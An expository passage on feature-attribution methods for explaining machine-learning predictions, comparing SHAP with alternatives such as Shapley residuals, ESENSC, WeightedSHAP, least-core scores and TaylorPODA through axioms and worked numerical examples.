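The equal split depends on additivity, or on consistency in Young's version. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) are suspicious of additivity, citing a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent" as the other axioms. They admit it is hard to do without. Dividing the whole total equally meets the other axioms, but it would give the same score to every feature that makes any difference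 in a linear model.

There is a decent argument for splitting the product 3x1x2 equally. Removing either feature removes all 3 points, so both are equally necessary, and v gives no reason to favour one over the other. But users often know things that v doesn't contain. Frye, Feige and Rowat argue in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) that the four axioms are often too restrictive for explaining models. They still average over orderings, but only over some of them, such as those that place causes before their effects. If a customer's country determines the currency of the account, and the country always comes first, the currency gets zero under the conditional average, because it adds no information once the country is known.

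In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) show that any probability distribution over orderings gives an efficient rule. So does any fixed way of dividing each dividend among its members, as long as the shares are never negative and add up to one. SHAP corresponds to equally likely orderings in the first case and equal shares in the second. They argue that efficiency is the axiom that matters for explanation, because it ties the scores to the quantity under study, and that the other axioms lend little support.

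One of their examples divides the variance of a model's predictions instead of a single prediction. The model is x1 + x2, and an unused third feature has a correlation of 0.8 with x1. Shapley shares give the unused feature 16% of the variance. A proportional rule gives it nothing and gives the other two features half each. That seems better if the aim is to find features the model doesn't use.

Symmetry is therefore a sensible default when we know only v, but it is harder to defend as a finding about which feature "really" produced the joint points.

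Lundberg and Lee tested in 2017 whether people divide credit the way SHAP does. In one task, a sickness score was 5 with either fever or cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. In another, three men earned 5 dollars because the best of them had answered five questions correctly, while the others had answered four and none. SHAP gives the two symptoms 1 each when both are present, and gives the men 3, 2 and 0 dollars. Participants' most common answers were much closer to SHAP's than to those of two rival methods. The groups were small, with 30 and 52 people. The researchers had also asked participants to assign credit for the output, so the result supports SHAP's way of dividing credit only among people who already accept that it should be divided.

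### Objections from Kumar and colleagues

The equal split looks worst when the features' values differ greatly in size. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies independent inputs, each of which averages zero. Every feature then gets the same score, whatever its value. With inputs of 10, 0.1 and 2, the output is 2 and each feature gets ⅔. But raising the first input by 1 adds 0.2 to the output, while raising the second by 1 adds 20, so the scores don't show which change would affect the output most.

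Another objection is that the scores depend on how the features are counted. Suppose the bank's data had a second column that was always identical to "large amount". Using the conditional average and the frequencies given earlier, SHAP gives the device 3.6 and the amount 1.85 when there are two features. With the duplicate as a third feature, the device gets 3.65 and the two amount columns get 0.9 each. The predictions are the same for every real payment, but the bar for "large amount" is about half as long. Kumar and colleagues point out that if one of the duplicates is a protected attribute and the other a harmless-looking proxy, two fairness audits of what is effectively the same model could produce different numbers. A dishonest developer can also abuse the marginal average by training the model to behave well on the impossible cases that this average creates.

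They also ask what the shares explain. The natural candidate is why the model made this prediction rather than the average one, but the average may match no real case. People also tend to explain an outcome by contrasting it with a particular alternative. In an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. To explain how it differs from an ordinary beetle, Lipton prefers the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. If v is 1 for long wings and 0 otherwise, SHAP gives a beetle with both mutations ⅔ for the temperature and ⅙ for each mutation. It ranks the temperature first, as Lipton would, but gives a third of the credit to the mutations, which he would leave out.

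People also can't tell from the scores how to get a better result. For example, suppa model has one input, x, and its output is 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0 with a variance of 1. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, compared with an average of 0, so the input's score is +2. That person might well try to raise x further, which would lower the output. This example counts against strict isolation as much as against SHAP, because with a single feature there is nothing to share and the score of 2 is the independent effect.

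The usual reply is that users must choose the game that fits their question. Kumar and colleagues themselves describe a proposal by Merrick and Taly in which the user picks the reference cases, so that the scores explain why the model gave one output rather than another. Suppose the bank's analyst wants to know why this payment got 6 points when the customer's last one, also large but from a familiar device, got 1. With that earlier payment as the baseline, the device gets 5 and the amount gets 0, and there is no interaction to divide because only the device differs. Il Idrissi and colleagues turn the reply into a procedure in which the user first chooses the quantity to explain, then a value function that equals this quantity when all features are present, and finally a rule for dividing it. They consider the value function the most important choice, since no division rule can repair a bad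 one.

This answers the complaint about averages well, but it only partly answers the complaint about duplicates, because someone still has to decide which columns count as players. It doesn't solve the problem with the multiplying model, because whenever the chosen game contains interactions, a single number per feature has to combine them with the independent effects.

### Shapley residuals

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) measures how much this merging loses. With two features, the four possible sets of present features are the corners of a square, and the marginal contributions are its sides. More features give a cube or its higher-dimensional equivalent. In the bank's square, two opposite sides are the device's contributions, 2 and 5. The method uses least squares to fit a number to each corner, so that the differences between corners are as close as possible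 to 2 and 5 on the device's sides and to 0 on the amount's sides. The device's SHAP score, 3.5, is the fitted number at the corner with all features minus the one at the empty corner. The errors that remain on the sides make up the Shapley residual.

The device's misfit is ±0.75 on each of the four sides, so its residual has length 1.5, half the interaction. The amount's residual has the same length. In the model 3.5x1 + 2.5x2, which produces the same two bars, both residuals are zero. In general, a feature's residual is zero exactly when the feature adds the same amount to every set, so residuals can differ between models that have the same SHAP scores.

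One example is a made-up admissions model that computes g + d − 2gd, where g is 1 for women and −1 for men, d is 1 or −1 for two departments, and a positive result means admission. A woman applying to department 1 gets 0 and is rejected, while a man applying to the same department gets 2 and is admitted. If g and d average zero, SHAP gives both features a score of 0 for the woman's rejection, because each feature's independent effect of 1 cancels its half of the interaction, −1. The residuals are not zero, so an auditor who saw them would know that the scores leave something out.

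With the conditional average, residuals also reflect correlation in the data. For the model x1 + 3x2 and the input (1,1), with correlation α between the features, the SHAP scores are 1 + α and 3 − α, and both residuals have length 2α. The model has no interaction between its features, so a residual alone doesn't show whether it comes from interaction in the model or correlation in the data.

In a 2021 experiment, Kumar and colleagues trained a small decision tree to predict whether an office was occupied from the light level and the hour. In one case, with a light level of 320 at hour 10, knowing the light alone raised the predicted probability from 0.24 to 0.40. Once the hour was known, adding the light lowered it from 0.25 to 0.01. The average of these two contributions is −0.04, so the light looks almost irrelevant on a chart, although it moved the prediction a lot in both directions and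 had a large residual.

Computing residuals requires the value of every set of features, which limits the method to about 20 or 30 features. Kumar and colleagues also did not test whether residuals help people make better decisions. A residual's length doesn't show which features interact with each other. One can compute residuals for groups of features to narrow down the possibilities, or report the interactions themselves, which is a different approach to explanation.

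### ESENSC, a cheaper way to divide the total

Exact SHAP scores need the value of every set too. *ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) still aims to divide the full change in the prediction, but uses far fewer values. It averages each feature's independent effect and its occlusion score. These averages rarely add up to the full change, so ESENSC divides the remainder, positive or negative, equally among the features for which at least one of the two numbers is nonzero. The other features get a score of zero.

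For the bank's payment, the averages are (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5 and (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, with no remainder, so the scores equal SHAP's. In the study room, the averages are 4 for the book and 1 each for the desk and the lamp. They add up to 6, which is 1 more than the output, so subtracting ⅓ from each gives scores of 3⅔, ⅔ and ⅔, which also equal SHAP's.

Hiraki and colleagues prove that, for four or more features, ESENSC is the only rule that meets five axioms. Two are the familiar efficiency and null player axioms. Pairwise interaction splitting requires the scores to equal the SHAP scores whenever a game has no interactions of three or more features. Restricted differential marginality requires the difference between two features' scores to be the same in two games if the difference between what they add to the same sets is the same in both, provided the same features share the remainder in both.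 Information parsimony allows the scores to depend on at most 2d + 2 values of v, where d is the number of features. For 20 features, that is 42 values instead of 1,048,576. SHAP meets every axiom except information parsimony, so the case for ESENSC over SHAP is that it requires less computation.

Suppose the study room also has a window, which adds 1 point whatever else is present, so that the output is 6. SHAP gives the window 1. The four averages used by ESENSC are 4, 1, 1 and 1. Their sum exceeds the output by 1, so ESENSC subtracts ¼ from each, leaving the window with 0.75. This score includes part of an interaction among the book, the desk and the lamp, although the window is not part of that interaction. ESENSC therefore fails weak isolation, which SHAP satisfies. It also fails consistency, because the window would score 1 if the other three objects did not interact, even though its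 marginal contributions would be the same.

Hiraki and colleagues themselves describe other ways ESENSC departs from SHAP. In one of their games, a player never lowers the value of any group, yet ESENSC gives it −0.05. A feature that matters only in medium-sized sets can get zero. When every feature shares in the remainder, all differences from SHAP come from interactions that involve at least three features but not every feature.

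ESENSC's scores stayed consistently close to exact SHAP in tests on neural networks and boosted trees trained on California house prices. Columns of random noise were added to vary the number of features, and the comparison covered up to 16 features, where exact SHAP is still computable. ESENSC did better than many of the usual approximations to SHAP, including sampling-based ones. Proportional rules were erratic, and they can fail badly when contributions have opposite signs. For example, if two features have independent effects of 10 and −9 and the total is 15, proportional division gives them 150 and −135. On a credit dataset with 6 to 16 features, ESENSC's rankings correlated almost perfectly with SHAP's. Its computing time grew roughly in line with the number of features, up to 512.

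These results support ESENSC as a faster substitute for exact SHAP, but they don't show whether SHAP's shares are the right ones, because exact SHAP was the reference in every comparison. The agreement could also be weaker for models with strong interactions among three or more features, where the two rules can give different shares.

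## The case for weighting contributions by how useful they are

SHAP shows the bank's analyst how many points each feature gets, but some users only want to know which features matter most. Kwon and Zou argue that these users don't need efficiency. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number changes their sum but not their ranking. For example, the new device ranks above the large amount whether their bars are 7 and 5 or 3.5 and 2.5.

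This is a good reason not to demand efficiency of a ranking, but it doesn't show that other weights would rank features better. To argue that they would, Kwon and Zou claim that marginal contributions to sets of some sizes carry more information about a prediction than others. SHAP has to weight all set sizes equally to make the scores add up, so it dilutes the informative contributions with uninformative ones. Anyone who doesn't need the scores to add up can choose the weights, and Kwon and Zou think the choice should depend on what the ranking is for.

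Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, explain how the weights affect a ranking of features. Suppose we approximate the value function v(S) by a constant plus one number for each feature present in S, and choose the numbers to fit v(S) as closely as possible across the sets S. Ranking features by those numbers gives the same order as ranking them by a semivalue, the kind of weighted average that SHAP and WeightedSHAP both use. The semivalue's weights determine how much a poor fit at each set size counts. Weights on small sets therefore suit someone who will know only a few features, while weights on large sets suit someone who wants to know what would change if one known feature went missing.

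### AUP and the search for weights

Choosing weights requires a measure of how good a ranking is. Kwon and Zou mostly use the area under the prediction recovery error curve, or AUP. Start with every feature hidden and reveal them one at a time, from the largest absolute score to the smallest. After each step, record how far the output still is from the actual prediction. AUP is the sum of these distances:

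AUP = Σ |v(N) − v(top k features)|, for k from 1 to d.

A lower AUP is better. For the bank's payment, with the fixed baseline, revealing the device first leaves an error of 4 points and then 0, so the AUP is 4. Revealing the amount first gives an AUP of 5.

WeightedSHAP ranks the features under each of its 13 candidate weightings and keeps the weighting with the lowest AUP. The search adds very little computing time. On a fraud-detection dataset, estimating the marginal contributions took 20.7 seconds per case and searching the weights took 0.18 seconds.

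AUP depends only on the order of the features, so it often leaves their scores undetermined. All 13 candidates rank the device above the amount, so they all have an AUP of 4. When candidates tie, Kwon and Zou's published procedure keeps the last one it tried, so the length of the device's bar depends on where the list of candidates ends. This doesn't matter to a user who reads only the ranking, but most charts also lead readers to compare the lengths of the bars.

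### Where SHAP's ranking does worse

Kwon and Zou begin with linear models of two correlated features. One such model is 1.5x1 + x2, where both features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. For the input (1, −2), the prediction is −0.5. Someone who knows only x1 would expect 2.1, an error of 2.6. Someone who knows only x2 would expect −3.8, an error of 3.3. Revealing x1 first therefore gives a better AUP. But the SHAP scores are 2.7 for x1 and −3.2 for x2, so SHAP puts x2 first. Kwon and Zou mapped such cases for two models and two levels of correlation. In all four maps, SHAP put the wrong feature first for some inputs, and it did so for more inputs when the correlation was higher.

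These are mistakes only if we accept AUP as the measure. With two features, the error left after revealing one equals the other's occlusion score, ignoring sign. Ranking by occlusion therefore always gives the lowest AUP, and the maps show where SHAP ranks the features differently. These models contain no interactions, and the disagreement comes from the conditional average, under which each feature carries information about the other.

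A larger simulation is better evidence for unequal weights. Kwon and Zou generated 100 equally correlated features, of which only 20 affected the outcome, and trained a linear model on 10,000 cases. At a correlation of 0.6, the first marginal contribution barely differs between relevant and irrelevant features. With the true coefficients, it is 11.26 times the feature's value for the most important feature and 10.86 times for an irrelevant one, because every feature is correlated with the 20 that affect the outcome. The last marginal contribution, which is the occlusion score, is zero for an irrelevant feature because all the other features are already known.

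However, the last marginal contribution was also the hardest to estimate from samples. Kwon and Zou therefore recommend a weighted average, which keeps much of the information and reduces the noise. With estimated contributions, they found the following averages over 100 test cases:

| Method | AUP | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Last marginal contribution | 1.49 | 9.23 |
| SHAP | 1.65 | 6.16 |
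| WeightedSHAP | 0.77 | 7.90 |

The standard errors of the AUP figures are between 0.03 and 0.08, so WeightedSHAP's lead is clear, while the gap between the other two is small. WeightedSHAP can beat both because it chooses the best candidate separately for each case, so its average AUP can be lower than that of any fixed weighting.

### Tests on real data

In 2022, Kwon and Zou compared WeightedSHAP with SHAP on four regression datasets and eight classification datasets, one of them synthetic. The real datasets had between 5 and 31 features and between 506 and about two million rows, of which they used at most 10,000. They tripled the number of features by adding columns that correlated with the originals but had no direct link to the outcome. The main models were boosted decision trees.

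WeightedSHAP had lower recovery errors throughout, but its AUP could not have been higher than SHAP's, because it picks the candidate with the lowest AUP and SHAP is one of the 13 candidates. The AUP results therefore show only the size of the improvement.

Accuracy on the true outcomes is a better test, because the search did not optimise it. On a dataset about aerofoil noise, the ten features that WeightedSHAP ranked highest gave a mean squared error of 0.53. On the fraud data, its top 14 features gave an AUC of 0.995, where 1 means perfect separation of fraud from normal payments. SHAP's ranking never did as well on either dataset. If "never" is literal, some of the features predicted the outcomes better than the full set did, because every ranking gives the same output once all the features are known. This is useful for choosing features, which is a different task from explaining what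 the model did with all of them.

The advantage also varied. With linear models, WeightedSHAP's accuracy was better than SHAP's or about the same. Kwon and Zou retuned the weights for a test that removes the most important features first. They acknowledge that no single attribution method does best at both adding and removing features, and that researchers have not agreed on how to measure the quality of an explanation.

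Later comparisons support the idea that the best weights depend on the task, but give less support to WeightedSHAP's particular list. Li and colleagues tested ten of its weightings on 12 datasets, using a measure that scores rankings higher when their top features raise the output quickly. No method came first on every dataset. The best of the ten weightings came first on only two, and the Banzhaf value, which isn't on the list, beat it on eight. Methods that fit the plain sum in other ways, such as by penalising large errors more heavily, came first on the other ten datasets.

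Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, found that the weighting that did best when features were added was often not the best when they were removed. They also proved a limit on all linear methods, including every semivalue, when the goal is to find a set of features that gives a high output while the remaining features give a low one. Because any such method compresses 2^d values into d numbers, there are pairs of sets that its scores cannot compare more reliably than a coin toss. Their alternative optimises this goal directly. On decision trees for nine datasets, it clearly beat the fixed weightings when features were added and was competitive when they were removed. Its scores are still weighted averages of marginal contributions, but the weights can differ between features and between sets of the same size. If a useful ranking is all that matters, there is little reason to make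 the weights depend only on set size.

### Features that help alone and hurt in the full input

Unequal weights may also matter to users who care about more than rankings. A feature can raise the output when few other features are known but lower it when all the others are, and an average over set sizes can hide this reversal. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, study this in image classifiers. They call a region a contextual distractor if adding it to the rest of the image lowers the class score by at least some positive amount γ, which means its occlusion score is −γ or lower. These regions are troublesome when they also raise the class score with most of the image hidden.

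*Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) gives an example with six features. Four useful features add 6, 8, 12 and 14 points whenever they are present, and two distractors add 5 points each. The output gains another 60 points if all four useful features are present and neither distractor is. The output is 50 with all six features and 100 without the distractors, so adding both distractors lowers it by 50 points.

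SHAP nevertheless gives each distractor +3. A distractor contributes 5 points to every set except one. When it joins exactly the four useful features, it removes the bonus and contributes −55, but this case has little weight in the average. Each distractor's score is also positive under all 13 candidates on WeightedSHAP's list, and the lowest is about 1.7. Even occlusion gives each distractor +5, because hiding one leaves the other in place and the bonus stays lost.

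### The least core

Nagarajan and colleagues compare semivalues with a different idea from game theory, the least core. It still divides the whole output, but it doesn't average marginal contributions. It looks at every set of features and asks how far the set's total score falls short of what the set produces on its own. The least core consists of the divisions that make the largest shortfall as small as possible. If x(S) is the total score of the features in S, and v is zero when no features are present, the problem is to find the smallest ε for which some scores satisfy

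x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every set S.

In the six-feature example, the useful features produce 100 on their own and the distractors produce 10, but the two groups' totals must add up to 50. Splitting the 60-point shortfall equally keeps the larger shortfall as small as possible. The useful features then get 70 and the distractors get −20, which leaves each group 30 points short, so ε is 30.

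This fixes the totals for the two groups but not the individual scores. For example, one valid solution gives the distractors 5 and −25. Researchers therefore need another rule to choose a single solution. A common rule picks the scores with the smallest sum of squares. The nucleolus instead minimizes the second-largest shortfall, then the third-largest, and so on.

| Feature | Occlusion | SHAP | Least core, smallest squares | Least core, nucleolus |
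|---|---|---|---|---|
| useful, adds 6 | 6 | 7 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| useful, adds 8 | 8 | 9 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| useful, adds 12 | 12 | 13 | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| useful, adds 14 | 14 | 15 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| each distractor | 5 | 3 | −10 | −10 |

The least core shows the harm that the distractors do together. But it would be misleading to read −10 as the effect of one distractor, because hiding just one lowers the output from 50 to 45. The smallest-squares rule also removes the differences between the useful features.

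The least core doesn't isolate effects either. For the bank's payment, if ε can't be negative, it contains every split that gives the device 2 to 5 points and the amount the rest. The smallest-squares rule selects the split that gives each 3 points. Raising the amount's coefficient from 1 to 4 would raise the device's score to 4.5, so this rule fails weak isolation, which SHAP satisfies. Kera and colleagues allow ε to be negative, and their version gives the device 3.5 points and the amount 2.5, the same as SHAP.

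### How the gap depends on the weights

Nagarajan and colleagues prove how far a semivalue and the least core must differ on a contextual distractor. Treat the region D as one feature, and let C be the m remaining features. Let r_j be D's average contribution to sets of j features from C, so r_m is its contribution to the full image. Let u_j be the weight that the semivalue places on those sets. They assume that r_j never rises as j grows, meaning that the region becomes less helpful on average as more of the image appears. Then, for every division in the least core,

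semivalue score of D − least-core score of D ≥ Σ u_j(r_j − r_m) − ε, for j from 0 to m − 1.

The scores add up to v(N), and C's total can be at most ε below v(C), so the least core gives D at most r_m + ε. The semivalue gives D the weighted average of all the r_j. Subtracting r_m + ε from that average gives the theorem's bound. Under the least core, then, a region's score can exceed its occlusion score by at most ε. If ε is large, the theorem may not guarantee any gap.

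If the two distractors are treated as one feature, r_j is 10 until all four useful features are present, and then −50. SHAP gives the pair (4 × 10 − 50)/5 = −2, and the least core gives it −20. The gap of 18 equals the theorem's minimum, 0.8 × 60 − 30. The same distractors had a SHAP total of +6 when scored separately, so grouping alone changes the sign.

A second result is that moving weight toward larger sets either lowers the distractor's semivalue score or leaves it unchanged. In this example the score is 10 − 60u_4, where u_4 is the weight on the full context. The score equals the least core's −20 when u_4 is 1/2 and falls to −50 when u_4 is 1.

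### Evidence from image classifiers

Nagarajan and colleagues tested this by training networks to recognise dogs, cats and birds. They added a red marker to every dog image and to 30% of the cat images, so the marker became a sign of "dog". For each network, they then selected 100 cat images in which the marker raised the cat score when little of the cat was visible and lowered it when the rest of the image strongly suggested a cat. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, SHAP gave the patches covered by the marker an average attribution of 0.220, while the least core gave them 0.041. For ViT-B/16, a transformer, the figures were 0.419 and −0.221.

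The researchers scored the whole marker as one feature, using the same two-parameter family of weights as WeightedSHAP, and found that shifting the weights had the predicted effect. With α = 4 and β = 1, which favours small sets, the marker's semivalue score exceeded its least-core score by 0.479 on ResNet-50 and 1.331 on ViT-B/16. With α = 1 and β = 4, the semivalue score was only 0.069 above the least-core score on ViT-B/16 and was 0.171 below it on ResNet-50.

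They also looked for natural distractors in Salient ImageNet, a collection of photographs in which people judged whether the features a network relies on belong to the main object. They kept 354 regions for ResNet-50 and 108 for ViT-B/16 that helped the prediction in weak contexts and hurt it in strong ones. For comparison, they chose 200 other regions per network that affected the prediction without this reversal.

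| Network and regions | Average SHAP score | Average least-core score | SHAP score higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, distractors | 2.34 | 1.26 | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50, comparison regions | 0.61 | 0.84 | 33.1% |
| ViT-B/16, distractors | 2.18 | 1.65 | 80.6% |
| ViT-B/16, comparison regions | 1.81 | 1.96 | 40.5% |

In one photograph of a stove, adding the fire when much of the stove was already visible lowered the stove score from 9.00 to 7.80. SHAP still assigned the fire 3.60, while the least core assigned it 0.85. In a photograph of a flagpole, adding the flag in a similar context lowered the score from 9.87 to 7.05, yet SHAP assigned the flag 3.76 and the least core assigned it 1.77.

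The comparison regions make it unlikely that SHAP gives every region more credit. But the researchers chose the distractors because they showed a reversal, so the results don't show how common such regions are. The least core's average scores for natural distractors are also positive, so a user would see less credit for the fire but no sign that it can lower the stove score.

The least-core scores are approximations too. An image of 64 patches has 2^64 possible sets of patches, and the marker experiment used about 6,400. In small artificial games, Kera and colleagues found that the smallest-squares rule gave every distractor a negative score when they used all the sets, but only 87.7% of distractors when they sampled a tenth of the sets. The true least core might therefore separate distractors from other regions more sharply than the approximations in these image experiments did.

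### The cost of extreme weights

If SHAP's average hides what a feature does in the actual input, the obvious remedy is to put all the weight on the full context. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) defines the property this would guarantee. A feature's score should be positive if removing that feature alone from the full input would lower the output, negative if it would raise the output, and zero if it would leave the output unchanged. Occlusion always has this property, but SHAP and the Banzhaf value can lack it.

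But Naudot and colleagues also show that occlusion can miss features that affect the output. Suppose a model with three features outputs 1 when only the second or only the third is present, and 0 otherwise. Hiding any one feature from the full input leaves the output at 0, so all three occlusion scores are zero, even though two of the features can each produce an output of 1 alone. Nagarajan and colleagues make the same point about contextual distractors, where concentrating weight on large sets can hide a region's real support for a class and concentrating it on small sets can hide its harm. According to *FW-Shapley* (2025), very high parameter values also put too much weight on a few set sizes to be ideal in practice.

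Showing each feature's first and last marginal contributions side by side would reveal many reversals, but not all, without any choice of weights. In the six-feature example, both contributions are +5 for each distractor, and the 50-point loss appears only when someone removes both distractors together.

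## The case for axioms that require isolation

The argument for SHAP starts from fair division, and the argument for WeightedSHAP starts from the search for better rankings. Neither starts from a feature's independent effect, although both methods include it in full. Other researchers think the axioms themselves should state where each effect belongs. Their axioms require only weak isolation, so the new device's score may still include some of the 3 joint points.

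### Deng and colleagues' principles

The idea grew out of attempts to compare attribution methods that seemed to have little in common. Deng, Zou and colleagues rewrote seven methods as different ways of distributing the terms of a Taylor expansion in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020), and extended this to fourteen in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021). They complained that nobody had properly defined the attribution problem. One change in output can be split into scores in infinitely many ways, and no theory explained which splits were reasonable. A Taylor expansion makes the question easier because each term involves a definite set of features. A term that involves only the device should go to the device, and a term that involves the device and the amount should go to those two features alone.

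This rule was one of three principles in the 2021 paper. The others were that the expansion should approximate the model closely and that the choice of baseline should be unbiased. On the MNIST and ImageNet image datasets, methods that followed more of the principles tended to perform better. This is only weak evidence for isolation, because the comparison counted all three principles together.

By 2023, Deng and colleagues had a different list, and all of it concerned the division of effects:

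- A feature's independent effect should go entirely to that feature.
- An interaction effect should go only to the features that take part in it.
- The shares of each interaction should add up to the whole interaction.

They defend the first principle by pointing out that no other feature influences a feature's independent effect, so none of that effect should be attributed to other features. They defend the second similarly, since only the members of a group produce the group's interaction. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT Rescale satisfy all three principles. DeepLIFT Rescale passes scores backward through a neural network by comparing each unit's activity with its activity at the baseline. The journal version, *Unifying Fourteen Post-Hoc Attribution Methods With Taylor Interactions* (2024), notes that researchers still had no universally accepted criterion for preferring one attribution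 method to another.

The size of an independent effect depends on the baseline, which the newer list no longer mentions, and on the point around which the model is expanded. The 2021 paper expanded the model around the input, while the 2023 paper expanded it around the baseline. Around the bank's input (1,1), the derivatives are 5 and 4, and the expansion splits the 6 points into 5 + 4 − 3. The device's independent effect is then 5, the same as its occlusion score, whereas expanding around the baseline gives 2. The requirement to give the device its whole independent effect therefore meant something different in each paper.

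### Precision, federation and zero-discrepancy

Tang and colleagues turned these principles into postulates in July 2025. They write a feature's score as a weighted sum of all the Taylor effects in the model:

score of i = Σ τ_ij × (independent effect of j) + Σ ζ_iS × (interaction effect of S).

The first sum runs over all features j and the second over all sets S of two or more features. The first two postulates restrict the coefficients, and the third restricts the scores:

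- Precision: τ_ij is 1 if i and j are the same feature, and 0 otherwise. An independent effect goes wholly to its own feature and to no other.
- Federation: ζ_iS is 0 if feature i is not in S. An interaction goes only to its participants.
- Zero-discrepancy: the baseline output plus all the scores equals the prediction.

Tang and colleagues argue that some existing methods include irrelevant terms in a feature's score, and some use relevant terms incompletely or more than once. They illustrate each postulate with a model of three features. Without precision, a method could credit x1 with a term that contains only x2. Without federation, a term that contains only x1 and x2 could be included in the score of x3. Without zero-discrepancy, a method could distribute only 90% of a three-way term.

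Real methods have the same faults as the unrestricted methods in these examples. Averaging outputs instead of marginal contributions violates precision, ESENSC violates federation, and occlusion violates zero-discrepancy.

The case for precision and federation is strong when an analyst reads each bar as information about one feature. If the device's bar grew because of an effect that didn't involve the device, the analyst would look for the cause in the wrong place. Zero-discrepancy needs a separate defence because lost or repeated points don't necessarily come from another feature. Tang and colleagues value this axiom mainly because it lets users draw a chart whose bars add up to the prediction, as SHAP's do.

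Zero-discrepancy is also slightly weaker than the third principle in the 2023 paper, because it restricts only the total of the scores. In the earlier model, x1 + x2 + x3 + 2x1x2 − 2x2x3, the interactions cancel when all three features equal 1. Scores of 1, 1 and 1 then meet the three postulates but violate the 2023 principle, because no feature receives any part of either interaction.

### How TaylorPODA works

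Tang and colleagues designed a method, TaylorPODA, to meet the postulates. Its formula starts from the occlusion score, which includes all of a feature's interactions in full, and subtracts the parts that should go to other participants:

TaylorPODA score of i = v(N) − v(N without i) − Σ (1 − ξ_iS) × H(S),

where the sum runs over all sets S of two or more features that include i. The number ξ_iS is feature i's share of the interaction of S. Each share lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the shares of all the members of S sum to one.

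Suppose the device's share of its interaction with the amount is 0.8 and the amount's share is 0.2. The device then scores 5 − 0.2 × 3 = 4.4 points, and the amount scores 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 1.6. The scores sum to 6. It is easier to see what they contain if we build them up from the dividends:

TaylorPODA score of i = H({i}) + Σ ξ_iS × H(S).

The device gets its own 2 points plus 2.4 of the joint points, and the amount gets its own 1 point plus the other 0.6.

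The shares come from a random search, which runs separately for each input:

1. Compute the output for every set of features, and from those outputs the dividends.
2. Draw shares for every group of two or more features from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates positive numbers that sum to one. With the settings used in the experiments, every possible split of an interaction is equally likely.
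3. Compute the scores and rank the features by absolute score.
4. Compute the AUP of that ranking.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 16 candidates, and keep the one with the lowest AUP.

Users can replace AUP with another objective. Tang and colleagues want adjustable shares because they consider SHAP's equal split a predefined assumption that can lead to arbitrary results, especially when little is known about the model.

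But the search can be arbitrary too. For the bank's payment, any share above ⅓ ranks the device first and gives an AUP of 4, the lowest possible value. The device's score could be anything between 3 and 5 points, and a second run would probably give a different number. SHAP's 3.5 is also in that range, so 4.4 is no better by the search's own measure.

The number of free shares the search must choose grows quickly with the number of features. A group of t features has t − 1 free shares, so a model with d features has d × 2^(d−1) − 2^d + 1 in total. That is 1 for two features and 769 for eight. Sixteen random draws cover very little of a 769-dimensional space. This may not matter much if many different shares produce the same good ranking, but then we can infer little about the shares from the ranking.

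### The cost of computing dividends

Each of the d features belongs to 2^(d−1) sets, and Tang and colleagues count 2^|S| model outputs for the dividend of each set S. Many of these outputs are the same, so a program that stores them needs only 2^d in total, as many as exact SHAP. The full calculation is impossible for an image of 28 × 28 pixels, which has 784 features.

For images, Tang and colleagues therefore subtract only the interactions of groups with at most c features. An earlier version of their paper set c to 2 for images of handwritten 3s and 8s. The resulting heat maps resembled those of SHAP and WeightedSHAP and highlighted the gaps on the left that distinguish a 3 from an 8.

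However, the shortcut no longer satisfies zero-discrepancy. The formula starts from occlusion scores, so any interaction it does not subtract remains in full in the score of every feature involved. In the study room example, the only interaction involves three objects, so the formula subtracts nothing when c = 2. The result is the occlusion scores, which sum to 9 although the output is 5.

Tang and colleagues give two reasons to expect small errors. Earlier research suggests that well-trained neural networks contain few large interactions, and in an example from their house-price model, most dividends were below 5% of the largest. But an image has a huge number of groups, and many small dividends can add up to a large error.

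Their other reason is a mathematical bound on the error for smooth models:

error ≤ 2M/(c + 1)! × (distance from baseline to input)^(c + 1),

where M is an upper limit on the derivatives of order c + 1. The bound is small when the input is close to the baseline. Its derivation assumes that the omitted corrections, each of which is a fraction of a dividend, can never have a larger sum than the dividends themselves. That is false when dividends have opposite signs. Suppose the shortcut omits two interactions of +1 and −1, and should have subtracted 0.1 of the first and 0.9 of the second. The dividends sum to zero, but the error is 0.8.

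### What the postulates leave open

Any shares that sum to one for each group satisfy all three postulates. The formula includes a feature's own dividend exactly once, which satisfies precision. It adds each interaction only to its participants' scores, which satisfies federation. Because the shares of each interaction sum to one, the scores together contain every dividend exactly once and add up to the full change in output.

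SHAP gives each member of a group of t features a share of 1/t, which is also the average of the shares that TaylorPODA draws before it selects a candidate. Integrated Gradients also meets the postulates, but with different shares. The postulates therefore can't justify choosing TaylorPODA's scores over SHAP's, or giving the device 4.4 points rather than 3.5.

Tang and colleagues distinguish TaylorPODA from SHAP by a fourth property, adaptation, which requires the shares to be adjustable to suit an objective. SHAP fails it because its shares are fixed. Axioms usually narrow the range of possible scores, but adaptation widens it and leaves the choice to the objective and the search. This is an advantage only if the user has an objective that should determine the shares.

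Adjustable shares also let other features influence a score indirectly. If the bank raised the coefficient of the large amount from 1 to 4, revealing the amount first would give an AUP of 5, lower than the 7 from revealing the device first. The search would then favor shares that put the amount first, and the device's score would lie between 2 and 4.5 points instead of between 3 and 5. Precision would still hold, because the score would still consist of the device's own 2 points plus a share of the joint points. But a change in the amount's independent effect would have lowered the range of likely scores for the device.

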